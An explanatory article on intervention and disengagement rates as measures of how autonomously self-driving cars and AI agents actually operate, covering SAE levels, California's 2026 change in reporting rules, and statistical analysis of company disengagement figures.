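# Disengagement and Intervention Rates as Measures of Realised Autonomy

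## What does an intervention rate measure, and how does it differ from a declared level of autonomy?

An intervention rate is the number of times a person steps in while a machine does a task, divided by the amount of work the machine did. Engineers use it mostly for self-driving cars, where it is commonly expressed as miles per intervention, and for robots that one operator supervises remotely. Researchers have recently begun to count interventions for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. In the broad sense, an intervention is any act by which a human takes over, corrects, approves, answers or redirects the system during the task. Disengagement, a narrower term from self-driving car testing, means that the system or the human switches off the driving system.

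Makers more often describe autonomy with a declared level, a grade they assign to a system based on its design. A company can call its car Level 4 before the car has driven a mile on a public road. The car's realised autonomy is how far it works without human involvement in a given use, which may be much lower than the grade suggests. Software can show the same gap. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes an agent's autonomy as its capacity to operate without external guidance, but an agent credited with that capacity may still need help during a week of work. Can people learn more about realised autonomy from a count of interventions than from a declared level?

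### What a level declares

The best-known levels come from the engineering association SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the car industry as J3016, divides the work of driving between a person and a system. At Level 0 the person does all of it. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed. At Level 2 it does both, but the person still watches the road and corrects the system. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is on. A Level 3 system may still call on a person to take over when it fails or reaches its limits. A Level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe stop without that help, though it works only under certain conditions, and a Level 5 system does the same wherever an ordinary driver could drive. All six levels describe a system's design. The maker assigns the level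 and nobody measures it. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively identify or verify the level of a given system.

In the standard's examples, a driver who ignores the road while Level 1 cruise control is running still has the role of driver. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still responsible for answering its requests, and the car is still Level 3. A Level 5 system that meets a road it can't handle does not automatically drop to Level 4. A company that tests a Level 4 design with a person at the wheel, ready to take over, is testing a Level 4 system, not a Level 2 one, because the level follows the design the company means to produce. Most intervention counts come from testing, so the declared level may be high even though a human is watching every second of the drive.

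The US Department of Transportation's 2016 policy guidance made manufacturers responsible for determining the automation level of their own systems, in both test and production vehicles, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The federal road-safety agency would review the designation and tell the manufacturer if it disagreed.

Levels also deliberately leave out how often a person has to take over. A system that relies on a person for the emergency takeover even occasionally is Level 3, not Level 4, and SAE International rules out fractional levels such as 4.7. A system that needs one such takeover a day therefore has the same level as a system that needs one a year.

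A declared level is useful because it defines the driver's job. Someone in a Level 2 car has to watch the road for every mile, even if the car goes wrong only once in 10,000 miles, and couldn't work out from that rate alone when it is all right to look away. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found that buyers take the levels into account when they choose a car, and that manufacturers and policymakers use them to communicate. It also found a mismatch between the topics the levels address and what these groups need, but concluded that a clearly better taxonomy would be hard to propose. An intervention rate is a record of what happened, so it can't replace the levels, but it may provide information they leave out.

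### Counts and exposure

An intervention rate is *N/E*, where *N* is the number of times people intervene and *E* is the exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity during which interventions are counted, measured in units such as miles, hours, tasks, sessions or decisions. Companies often quote the inverse, *E/N*, as in miles per intervention, so that a bigger number looks better.

The choice of exposure matters more than it seems to. Take an invented log from one test car on one day, half of it in the city and half on the freeway:

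| | Miles | Hours | Trips | Interventions | Miles per intervention | Interventions per hour | Interventions per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Freeway | 120 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Whole day | 140 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 17.5 | 2 | 0.67 |

The car needed one-sixth as many interventions per mile on the freeway as in the city, the same number per hour, and five times as many per trip. All three figures are correct. They differ because the car covers more miles in an hour on the freeway and because freeway trips are longer. A passenger who wants to get home without a human stepping in cares about the rate per trip, while an employer who pays someone to sit in the car may care more about the rate per hour.

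An average also doesn't show how the interventions cluster. If all four city interventions happened in one trip through roadworks, nine of the ten trips ran without help. If they happened in four separate trips, only six did. The rate is 0.4 per trip in both cases, so the share of tasks that a system finishes without intervention has to be reported separately. A plain count also doesn't reflect how much work each intervention took, since a tap on the brake and twenty minutes of driving by hand each add one to *N*.

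*E* should include only miles driven with the system on. Suppose the driver also drove 60 miles by hand that day. Nobody could have intervened in those miles, but counting them would raise the total to 200 and the result from 17.5 miles per intervention to 25.

Intervention rates are also hard to estimate from small counts. If the car had finished its 140 miles with no intervention, miles per intervention would be undefined (140 divided by zero), and the log would still be consistent with a true rate as high as about one intervention per 47 miles. That is the usual 95% upper bound for zero events, roughly 3/*E*. It assumes that interventions occur independently and at a steady rate, and a single stretch of roadworks can violate that assumption.

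### Who steps in, and why

The person who can intervene in a test vehicle is normally a safety driver, who sits in the car and watches it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for such tests, calls this person a test driver. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the state's new rules, the test driver must monitor the vehicle's surroundings, the vehicle's responses (such as steering and braking) and the behaviour of the driving system. The driver must also be able to take over immediately.

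When no one is in the driver's seat, a vehicle gets help remotely. A remote assistant advises the vehicle, but the automated system still does all the driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 car stops for an object in its lane that appears too big to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the system to proceed. A remote driver, by contrast, steers and brakes in real time, which SAE International does not count as driving automation.

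Remote assistance does not change a car's declared level of autonomy. A car that needs remote help at every second junction and a car that needs none all week can both be Level 4. Counting remote assistance events would show the difference, but counting safety-driver takeovers would not, because the count would be zero for both cars.

Interventions differ in who starts them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, describe two kinds of disengagement in California's data. The system starts an automatic disengagement when it detects a failure or a situation where it is unsure what to do, while drivers start a manual one when they believe the situation will become dangerous unless a human takes control. The automatic kind is roughly comparable to an agent-initiated stop, in which an AI agent pauses to ask a person for information, a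 choice or an approval.

They also differ in why they happen, and the reasons are easy to run together:

- Failure: a sensor drops out and the system hands back control, or the driver sees the car drifting towards a parked truck.
- Precaution: the driver takes over beside a school gate although the car has done nothing wrong, or the system gives up in heavy rain because its confidence has fallen below a threshold.
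- Routine end of a run: the shift is over, or the freeway is.
- Preference: the driver would like to be in the faster lane.

Some switches to manual driving provide little information about what the system can do. At the end of a freeway, a Level 4 freeway system may alert the person in the driver's seat to resume driving. SAE International does not class this alert as a "request to intervene", because the system can stop safely if the person does nothing. Someone counting every switch to manual driving would still include this one.

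Suppose that, of the eight interventions in the invented log, two were failures, three were precautions, two were ends of runs and one was a matter of taste. The car then drove 17.5 miles per intervention if all eight count, but 70 if only failures do. This fourfold difference comes entirely from the definition. California's old disengagement count used a broad definition, which, according to the California DMV, also included precautionary and routine interventions.

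Sorting disengagements by reason works less well when a driver takes over as a precaution, because nobody finds out what the system would have done next. The only way to estimate that is to replay the moment in simulation. Bloomfield and colleagues cite simulations by Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, which suggested that about one in five of the reported manual disengagements would have ended in a collision without the human. The others may still have been necessary, since a car can run a red light without hitting anything.

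Any of these figures also depends on the conditions in which the system operated. The operational design domain is the conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and time of day, for which the maker designed the system. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. It might go for months without an intervention, but that would not show how it would perform in city traffic. The declared level would not show this either, since the base vehicle and a city robotaxi can both be Level 4. But a maker can lower its intervention rate without improving how its cars drive, simply by not running them in the rain.

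### Independence, competence and safety

People who quote an intervention rate tend to want to know how independent the system is of humans, how competent it is at the task, or how safe it is. A system can rank high on one of these and low on the others.

An intervention count comes closest to measuring independence and is a weaker measure of competence. A delivery robot that meets a blocked pavement might wait forty minutes until the way is clear. No one intervenes, but the parcel is late. A coding agent might never ask anything and hand over the wrong program, and its log would show no interventions if its user noticed only afterwards. The count can also make a system look less competent than it is. If a hospital requires a pharmacist to approve every dose that a dispensing machine prepares, the machine has at least one intervention per task even if it never makes a mistake. To measure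 competence, someone has to record whether each task came out right alongside the number of interventions.

An intervention rate measures safety even less directly, because interventions often keep the system safe. A nervous driver who takes over at every doubtful moment raises the rate but lowers the risk. A driver who looks at a phone misses necessary interventions, so the rate falls while the risk of a crash rises. Bloomfield and colleagues make a related point about individual sensors, whose failures may go unreported if another part of the vehicle made up for them, or if nobody detected them and no crash followed. Declared levels don't measure safety either. SAE International warns against inferring that a system is unsafe because it occasionally needs a remote human for its emergency takeover and so belongs at Level 3.

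California dropped its disengagement count in 2026 because, in the California DMV's view, it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". This is a strong objection to using the count to measure safety, but a much weaker one to using it to measure independence, since even a precautionary takeover shows that the car did not drive that stretch of road alone. The count still depends on the car, the person watching it and the road, and a single number cannot separate their effects.

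## What did California require companies to report, and why did it stop?

California passed a law on autonomous vehicles in 2012. From 2014, the DMV's rules under that law required every company testing these vehicles on public roads to report its disengagements once a year. The DMV ended this requirement in new rules adopted on 28 April 2026. Companies now report system failures and several other events. System failures are a narrower category than disengagements, but the new rules also apply to commercial driverless services, which never had to report disengagements.

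### What the old reports contained

Former section 227.50 of Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode when the technology had failed or when the driver had to take over for the vehicle to operate safely. The second condition covered many cases where nothing had broken, such as a driver braking because the car was creeping towards a cyclist. On a plain reading, at least, companies did not have to report a driver switching the system off at the end of a shift.

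California measured exposure in autonomous miles. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a draft of the new testing rules that shows the old and new wording together, contains the earlier definition of autonomous mode. A car was in autonomous mode whenever its technology performed the driving task, whether or not a person was actively supervising, so autonomous miles included supervised ones.

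Each company reported its mileage and its disengagements, including the circumstances, locations and conditions in which they happened, according to the California DMV's February press release, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The reports cover 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025, when companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles. The DMV meant the reports to give some insight into what each permit holder was doing, and warned that it had not designed them for comparing companies.

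Companies did not have to report driving on private roads, in other states or in simulation, so a company could do its roughest early testing on a closed track and bring only a more mature system to public streets. They also did not have to report on systems below Level 3, so the level a company declared determined whether it had to count takeovers. Under the new rules, the California DMV can look beyond the company's label and use manufacturer demonstrations, reports from other regulators and press coverage to decide whether a vehicle belongs at Level 3 or above.

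The most important omission for realised autonomy was that companies did not have to report disengagements for vehicles on a deployment permit. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment to include letting members of the public operate the vehicles and carrying passengers or goods for a fee, outside a testing programme. When a company moved its robotaxis from a testing permit to a deployment permit, their miles and takeovers no longer appeared in the reports.

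### How the DMV changed its mind

The DMV at first planned to keep disengagement reports and require more of them. The draft rules it published on 25 April 2025 still had a section on reporting disengagements, and Daimler Truck North America objected that companies would have to file every month. The DMV received 80 written comments on the draft and heard 30 speakers at a hearing in San Francisco on 10 June.

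Several of the objections came from companies that develop self-driving trucks. California had until then barred autonomous vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds from its roads, so the draft would have brought their trucks into the disengagement reports for the first time. The California DMV summarises what they wrote:

- Aurora found the definition of disengagement too broad and feared that the public would misread the numbers. It wanted quarterly reports on objective, safety-relevant events, set beside figures for human drivers.
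- Kodiak and Stack AV both argued that disengagements are not reliable indicators of safety. They wanted California to follow the federal crash-reporting order instead.
- Daimler preferred to rely on federal crash reports, police notices and the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.
- Volvo Autonomous Solutions asked the DMV to concentrate on safety-relevant events rather than broad thresholds for disengagements or braking.

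The truck developer Plus also supported the industry's position at the hearing. The DMV replied to all of them in much the same way, saying it would drop disengagement reporting.

In its Final Statement of Reasons, the California DMV accepts almost all of the industry's argument. It says that disengagements, system failures and immobilisations (roughly, a driverless vehicle getting stuck) overlap because the automated system stops driving in each case. Of the three, it argues, disengagements have the weakest connection to safety, since people often switch a system off for discretionary or routine reasons, especially when a test driver is on board. Companies therefore have to spend time and money producing extra reports that have little to do with safety.

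The burden on companies seems to have been a separate reason for ending the requirement. James Kaen, a member of the public, complained that the draft was overly burdensome and would delay the technology. The DMV replied that it had taken steps to reduce the burden, including removing disengagement reporting.

Other members of the public wanted the DMV to act on event counts. Two of them proposed a "strike system", in which the state would record close calls that a vehicle could not avoid, or would call a public hearing once a company had more than three accidents. The company could then face suspension. The DMV rejected the idea because it thought a fixed number of events was too rigid and too similar to how states police human drivers. It preferred to judge the whole system on both the safety case and the reported events, and it kept the power to suspend a permit at any time if the vehicles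 proved unsafe.

Supporters of the old reports had little reason to defend them in this first round, because the draft kept them. The DMV later allowed shorter comment periods on revised drafts, of about two weeks each, in December 2025 and from 21 January 2026.

### What companies report now

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the final rules. They replace the single annual report with several streams of data:

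| Report | What triggers it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably, followed by a human takeover | Testing with a driver (monthly); deployed Level 3 vehicles (quarterly) |
| Vehicle immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops performing the driving task | Driverless testing; deployed Level 4 and 5 vehicles (quarterly) |
| Hard braking | Braking above a numerical threshold | Testing, with or without a driver (monthly) |
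| Miles travelled | Autonomous driving on public roads | Testing (monthly); deployment (quarterly) |
| Crash | A crash in California that federal rules require the company to report | Testing and deployment |
| Police notice | An alleged traffic violation by a vehicle driving itself | Testing and deployment |

The first category's full name is "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The California DMV defines it as a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. The definition includes cases where the system's performance is degraded or inhibited. During testing, a company has to report such a failure only if the test driver takes over in response.

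A company has to report an event only if the system fails and the driver reacts, and many events meet only one of these conditions. If a driver takes over because the car has reached the edge of its operational design domain, the company doesn't have to report it, because leaving the domain isn't a system failure. It also doesn't have to report a sensor failure that the driver doesn't notice. For each event it reports, the company gives the date, the time and the coordinates to four decimal places, which locates the event to within about 11 metres. It also has to explain the cause in language that a non-technical person can follow.

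The California DMV is inconsistent about which test vehicles system failure reports cover. Its section-by-section explanation of the rules ties these reports to testing with a driver and doesn't mention a level. But in its replies to Daimler, Kodiak, Stack and Volvo, the DMV says that system failure reports cover Level 3 systems, while immobilisation reports cover Levels 4 and 5. If the replies were right, a takeover in a Level 4 prototype with a test driver on board would appear in neither report, since only a driverless vehicle can have an immobilisation. The section-by-section explanation is probably correct, since it agrees with the February press release, in which the DMV also referred to failures during testing with a driver.

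An immobilisation report is the nearest equivalent for a vehicle with no test driver. Immobilisations include cases where the vehicle brings itself to a stable stop to reduce the risk of a crash. The company reports when and where the immobilisation happened, the vehicle's identification number, the road's speed limit and any manual intervention. Manual intervention means a person drove the vehicle or, if it has no manual controls, a remote driver supported it. Advice from a remote assistant would not count.

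Hard braking is the only category with a numerical threshold. A company has to report it when a vehicle in autonomous mode, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, does both of the following:

- it slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour);
- it brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared, or about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second.

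A car braking at just over 5 metres per second squared has to keep it up for about 0.6 seconds before the event counts, because half a second would slow it by only 2.5 metres per second. The California DMV narrowed this category after companies commented on the draft, because it did not want to collect reports of harmless or even prudent braking and mislead the public. It also dropped a requirement that companies explain what caused each event and what they did about it. The speed-limit condition excludes slower residential and city streets, where sudden stops for pedestrians are probably more common.

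The remaining data come from outside the driving system. Companies send the DMV the crash reports they already file with the federal road-safety agency. Police officers have been able to issue notices for alleged traffic violations since 1 July 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. The manufacturer must pass each notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review.

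Companies also need these records to get permits. They must test with a driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy a driverless vehicle commercially. Each stage of testing requires at least 50,000 miles for most light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Under an earlier draft of the California DMV deployment rules, applicants would have summarised their disengagements over the previous twelve months. Level 3 applicants now report their system failures for that period instead, and Level 4 and 5 applicants report their immobilisations. Truck companies may count some testing in other states towards the required mileage if they submit the same kinds of reports for those miles. The DMV will therefore receive reports of at least some out-of-state failures, which the old reports left out.

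### How well the reasons hold up

The California DMV bases its case on the claim that companies had to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, even a routine one. That claim is hard to reconcile with the wording of the rule, former section 227.50, which covered only technology failures and takeovers required for safe operation. As late as February 2026, the DMV described a disengagement as a takeover due to "a technology failure or other concern". That description fits a precautionary takeover fairly well, but not a routine deactivation at the end of a shift.

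This has at least two possible explanations. The DMV may have been thinking of its own April 2025 draft, whose definition Aurora had called too broad. Or companies may have been reporting more than they had to, in which case clearer instructions would have removed the routine entries without abolishing the reports.

In the invented log, the test car drove 17.5 miles per event if every deactivation counts, and 70 if only failures count, as under the new rule. As worded, the old rule counts the two failures plus the three precautions, if safe operation required them, which gives 28 miles per event. If a company's record looks much better in the new reports than in the old ones, the change of definition could account for all of the difference.

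In one passage of the Final Statement, the DMV writes that disengagement reports gave no meaningful safety insight. In another, it makes the weaker claim that disengagements are no longer "the most meaningful metric" of safety performance. The weaker claim is easy to accept, since a crash has more to do with safety than a nervous driver braking. The stronger claim needs evidence, but in explaining why it removed the requirement, the DMV cites the industry's comments and offers no analysis of the reports it had been collecting since 2014.

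There is still a good argument for the change. Counting every cautious takeover makes a company look worse if it trains its drivers to step in early, and the company could improve its figures by telling them to wait longer. The DMV says it wants data on actual performance, not on "conservative safety practices". If the new rule makes test drivers less reluctant to take over, it could make the roads safer, even if the public learns less from the numbers.

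But the new category depends heavily on a company's judgement of what went wrong. Suppose a car with working sensors and no error messages begins a left turn across the path of a cyclist, and the test driver brakes. Under the old wording, the company had to report this because safe operation required the takeover. Under the new wording, it has to report it only if a bad decision by the software counts as a malfunction or degraded performance, and the rules don't make clear whether it does. The word "malfunction" suggests that something has to break. But the categories that companies must use to describe the cause suggest a wider reading, because they include weather, construction and the actions of other road users, which are not faults in the vehicle. Two companies could interpret the rule differently in good faith and report very different numbers for similar driving.

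The DMV can ask for more information about a failure, but it could question a company's decision not to report one only if it learned of the event some other way, perhaps from a crash report or a police notice. Reporting hard braking involves less judgement, because anyone with the vehicle's data can check whether the braking passed the threshold. But hard braking isn't an intervention, and a count of it leaves out drivers who take over gently.

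The DMV could instead have kept the broad count and required a reason for each entry. Readers could then have excluded shift changes while still counting precautionary disengagements. Companies would still have had to judge the reasons, but the vehicle's log records each switch out of autonomous mode, so an auditor could check that a company had reported them all. Checking that a company has correctly identified all its malfunctions is much harder. The drawback is the extra paperwork, which companies were already objecting to.

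A regulator trying to identify dangerous vehicles can probably do without reports of most precautionary takeovers, especially now that it receives immobilisation reports from commercial driverless services, but researchers trying to measure realised autonomy have lost a large part of the evidence from testing.

### When the new reports begin

The California DMV gave companies 120 days from the date the rules took effect to set up reporting of system failures, immobilisations, mileage and hard braking during tests. The DMV says some provisions took effect on adoption and others later. If the 120 days began on 28 April 2026, they ended on 26 August, and the first monthly reports would reach the DMV in the autumn. Quarterly reports on deployed vehicles are due at the end of March, June, September and December.

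The rules may not last in their present form. Inside Global Tech reports that the California Teamsters union has vowed legal action and leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn the rules.

The DMV did not say in its February or April announcement when it would publish the new data, or in how much detail. The disengagement reports to 30 November 2025 are therefore the last full-year public record of takeovers in California testing. Unless the DMV separately collects data for December 2025 to late August 2026, there will be no such record for those months.

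## What do the reported figures show, and can companies be compared by them?

In the last full reporting year, from December 2024 to November 2025, Zoox averaged 60,682 test miles per disengagement in California, Waymo 19,234 and Nuro 646. Waymo and Amazon's Zoox develop their own robotaxis, while Nuro is working on one with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. The figures come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a February 2026 press release in which the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog tallied the DMV's data. The last column shows how much chance alone might have changed each average.

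| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,300 to 99,300 |
| Waymo | 3,346,708 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

Consumer Watchdog had a motive to make Uber's partner look bad, because it was campaigning against a ballot measure that Uber had filed to limit its liability. But the averages do follow from the miles and the counts. The three companies' miles add up to 4.7 million, about half of the more than 9 million that the DMV announced for the year. Other companies presumably drove some of the remaining miles, and some of those miles may have been driven without a safety driver, which the DMV counted separately the year before. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives 3,945,171 miles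 with a safety driver and 552,895 without. The rows for Waymo and Zoox may therefore not cover all their testing.

Nuro's average of 646 miles between disengagements doesn't establish Consumer Watchdog's headline claim that Nuro could not go 700 miles without human intervention. If disengagements happen at random and at a steady rate, a fraction e^(−700/646), or about 34%, of the gaps between them would have been longer than 700 miles.

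### How much of the difference could be chance?

Zoox's average depends on only 20 disengagements. If its cars had driven the same miles again with the same software, the count might easily have been 15 or 26. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty with an exact Poisson interval, which treats disengagements as independent events that happen at a constant rate per mile. If μ is the number expected over the year, the probability of seeing exactly *k* is

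P(*k*) = e^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!

The lower limit for μ is the value at which a count of 20 or more would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the value at which a count of 20 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. For Zoox, the limits are 12.2 and 30.9 disengagements. Dividing 1,213,646 miles by these limits gives about 99,300 and 39,300 miles per disengagement. For a count of *N*, the chi-squared distribution gives the two limits as ½χ²(0.025; 2*N*) and ½χ²(0.975; 2*N* + 2).

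The three intervals in the table don't overlap, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the ranking. But the intervals account only for chance, and not for differences in driving conditions, such as how busy each company's roads were.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful for cars in development. Engineers change the software during the year, and one bug can cause a dozen disengagements in a week before anyone fixes it. When disengagements cluster like this, the interval understates the uncertainty. If Zoox's 20 disengagements were ten pairs, each with a single cause, its interval would widen to about 33,000 to 127,000 miles, which is still above Waymo's.

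For a company with no disengagements, the same formula gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*E*, because the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% at about μ = 3. A company would need to drive about 182,000 miles without a disengagement to show that it does at least as well as Zoox's average. Nuro drove fewer miles than that in the year, so it could not have shown this even with no disengagements.

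Crashes are much rarer than disengagements, so statistical proof based on them takes far more driving. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019), Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, puts the American average at roughly one death per 80 million miles. By the same rule, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. All the companies testing in California in 2018 drove a combined total of about 2 million miles, according to techyes' *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, an unofficial copy of an article from The Verge. Disengagements were probably attractive as a measure partly because they were common enough to count.

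### Have the rates improved?

Most companies reported large improvements in the early years. The next table gives selected figures, mostly from news coverage of the reports. The Robot Report is the source for 2017 and 2018, and Claims Journal (2020) for Zoox in 2019 and Apple in 2018 and 2019. Nuro's 2019 figure comes from thevergetoday's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, another unofficial copy from The Verge, and its 2024 figure comes from Consumer Watchdog. The 2020 figures come from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, and the 2021 figures from techyes' *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021*. Each reporting year ends on 30 November.

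| Year | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Waymo 5,596; Cruise 1,254; Zoox 283 |
| 2018 | Waymo 11,017; Cruise 5,205; Zoox 1,923; Nuro 1,028; Apple about 1 |
| 2019 | Nuro 2,022; Zoox about 1,700; Apple 118 |
| 2020 | Waymo 29,945; Cruise 28,520 |
| 2021 | Waymo about 7,900; Zoox 7,756; Apple 20 |
| 2024 | Nuro 2,044 |

The reported figures did not improve every year. Waymo had 21 disengagements in 2020 and 292 in 2021, and its average distance between them fell by almost three-quarters. According to techyes, Waymo attributed the rise in disengagements to a new vehicle.

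An annual average also hides what happened during the year. From December 2017 companies had to give the exact date of each disengagement, and Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous*, used the dates to estimate how the rate changed over time. They took two years of reports, up to November 2019, from Waymo, Cruise (then the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors), Pony AI and Zoox. In their model, the expected rate of disengagements for car *i* on day *t* is

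λ*ᵢ*(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) · *xᵢ*(*t*)

where *xᵢ*(*t*) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(*t*) is the underlying rate per thousand miles for the whole fleet. Companies reported mileage only by month, so the team spread each month's miles evenly over its days.

The team then fitted several curves for λ₀(*t*). Three of them came from software engineering, where the failure rate of a program tends to fall as engineers find and fix its bugs. The simplest, the Musa-Okumoto model, is

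λ₀(*t*) = θ₂ / (1 + θ₁θ₂*t*)

where θ₂ is the starting rate and θ₁ determines how quickly it falls. If θ₁ is zero, the rate stays constant. The team also fitted a flexible curve, a spline, which can bend wherever the data require it. The results, with rates per thousand miles, were:

| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Average rate | Estimated change over the two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
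| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 | about 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.120 | about 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 190,871 | 43 | 0.225 | about 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 32 | 97,780 | 58 | 0.593 | constant at about 0.6 |

By the end, Waymo and Cruise were both at about one disengagement per 20,000 miles. Pony AI seems to have improved a hundredfold, from one per 100 miles to one per 10,000, but its starting rate is uncertain because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. For Zoox, the estimate of θ₁ was zero. Its 58 disengagements may have been too few to show a slow improvement, since the 95% interval around its rate runs from one per 2,200 miles to one per 1,300.

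The Poisson intervals above assume that all cars in a fleet share one disengagement rate and that this rate stays constant over time. Hong and colleagues found almost no sign that some cars in a fleet disengaged more often than others after allowing for mileage, so the first assumption held up well in this period. However, the rate changed over time, at least for three of the four companies.

Hong and colleagues interpret a falling rate as a sign of more reliable technology, but note that the data do not include the car's speed or the kind of road. A company could have produced the same decline by gradually moving its tests to quieter streets.

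### Who switched the system off, and why?

Across the industry, humans started 86% of disengagements on average in the reports for 2022 and 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024). Some of these drivers took over only out of caution. Consumer Watchdog, however, described Waymo's 19,234 miles as the distance its cars could go before the computer disengaged.

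*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) cites an earlier study which found that automatic disengagements became rarer as companies gained experience, while manual ones stayed frequent. Ward attributes this to people's continuing lack of trust in the technology. But a system can hand back control only when it detects a problem. As engineers fix the faults the software can detect, a larger share of the remaining ones are probably faults that the driver has to catch. A high share of manual disengagements could therefore come from drivers who distrust the system, from necessary interventions, or from both.

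*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) examines the causes of more than 2,500 disengagements reported for 2021. It distinguishes system faults, such as a software deadlock, from functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken but the sensors or software aren't good enough for the situation. In one example of an insufficiency, a car's cameras track a pedestrian correctly, but the software fails to predict that she will cross the street, and the driver takes over. Insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did.

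It is unclear whether a bad decision by working software counts as a malfunction in California's new system failure reports. If companies decide that it doesn't, they could omit about five-sixths of the disengagements in these two groups.

Ward tried to sort the causes given in the 2023 reports by using software to group descriptions with words in common, then labelling each group by hand. The 6,584 entries contained only 312 distinct descriptions, because each company tended to reuse its templates. More than half the entries fell into one group, in which the car had departed from expected safe behaviour. In 1,926 of these, or 29% of the year's total, the company attributed the disengagement to a wrong prediction that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan.

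A company that disengages often and explains it with one stock sentence can dominate a count of reported causes, so the 29% figure should not be read as the share of self-driving cars' problems caused by wrong predictions. Fu and colleagues also found the companies' descriptions ambiguous, and they used more than ten hours of public road-test videos to see what the cars had done wrong.

There is less evidence on crashes, and neither of two early studies in Ward's review shows that companies with fewer disengagements per mile also have fewer crashes per mile. The first found one accident for every 178 disengagements in the reports up to January 2017, so a disengagement seldom ends in a crash. This ratio is a poor measure of safety, because a company that halved its disengagements but had as many crashes as before would have twice as many crashes per disengagement, although its cars were no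 more dangerous. The second study found that accidents rose with autonomous miles, as expected with more driving.

### What did each company count?

Google's first report covered September 2014 to November 2015. In 272 cases the car detected a failure and alerted the driver, who took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond, according to Fortune (2016). The distance between these failures rose from 785 miles at the end of 2014 to 5,318 miles a year later. Google also reported 69 cases in which the driver chose to take over.

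Google replayed those 69 takeovers in a simulator to see which had mattered. According to 9to5Google's coverage of the report, the car would have hit something in 13 cases and been at fault in ten of them, including two collisions with traffic cones. Google thought contact unlikely in the other 56 cases. Consumer Watchdog reported that Google still found behaviour in those cases that might cause contact elsewhere, including problems with recognising traffic lights and yielding to pedestrians.

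Google's drivers made 69 takeovers. In simulation, 13 of these prevented a collision. Ten of the 13 collisions would have been the car's fault, and eight of those ten would have involved more than a traffic cone. The same driving can therefore be reported as 69 events or as few as eight, depending on what is counted. Templeton recommends replaying takeovers in a simulator, but the simulator has to guess how other road users would have reacted, and Google's own engineers built the one it used. A rival without a comparable simulator could report only the number of takeovers.

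Google's apparent progress also depends on which figure is used. Waymo (2017), formerly Google's self-driving car project, announced that its "safety-related" disengagements had fallen from 0.8 per thousand miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016. The 2015 rate equals one disengagement per 1,250 miles, about a quarter of the 5,318 miles per disengagement that Google had reported for the end of that year. The 5,318-mile figure covered only detected failures, at the end of a period of rapid improvement.

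Companies also had to decide which events the rule covered. According to techyes, Cruise left a takeover at a red light out of its 2018 report because of how it interpreted the rule. Other companies may have made the opposite choice, since the California DMV complained in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* that routine deactivations were overreported. According to the article that techyes copied, the reports also had no standard process, and nobody could verify the data.

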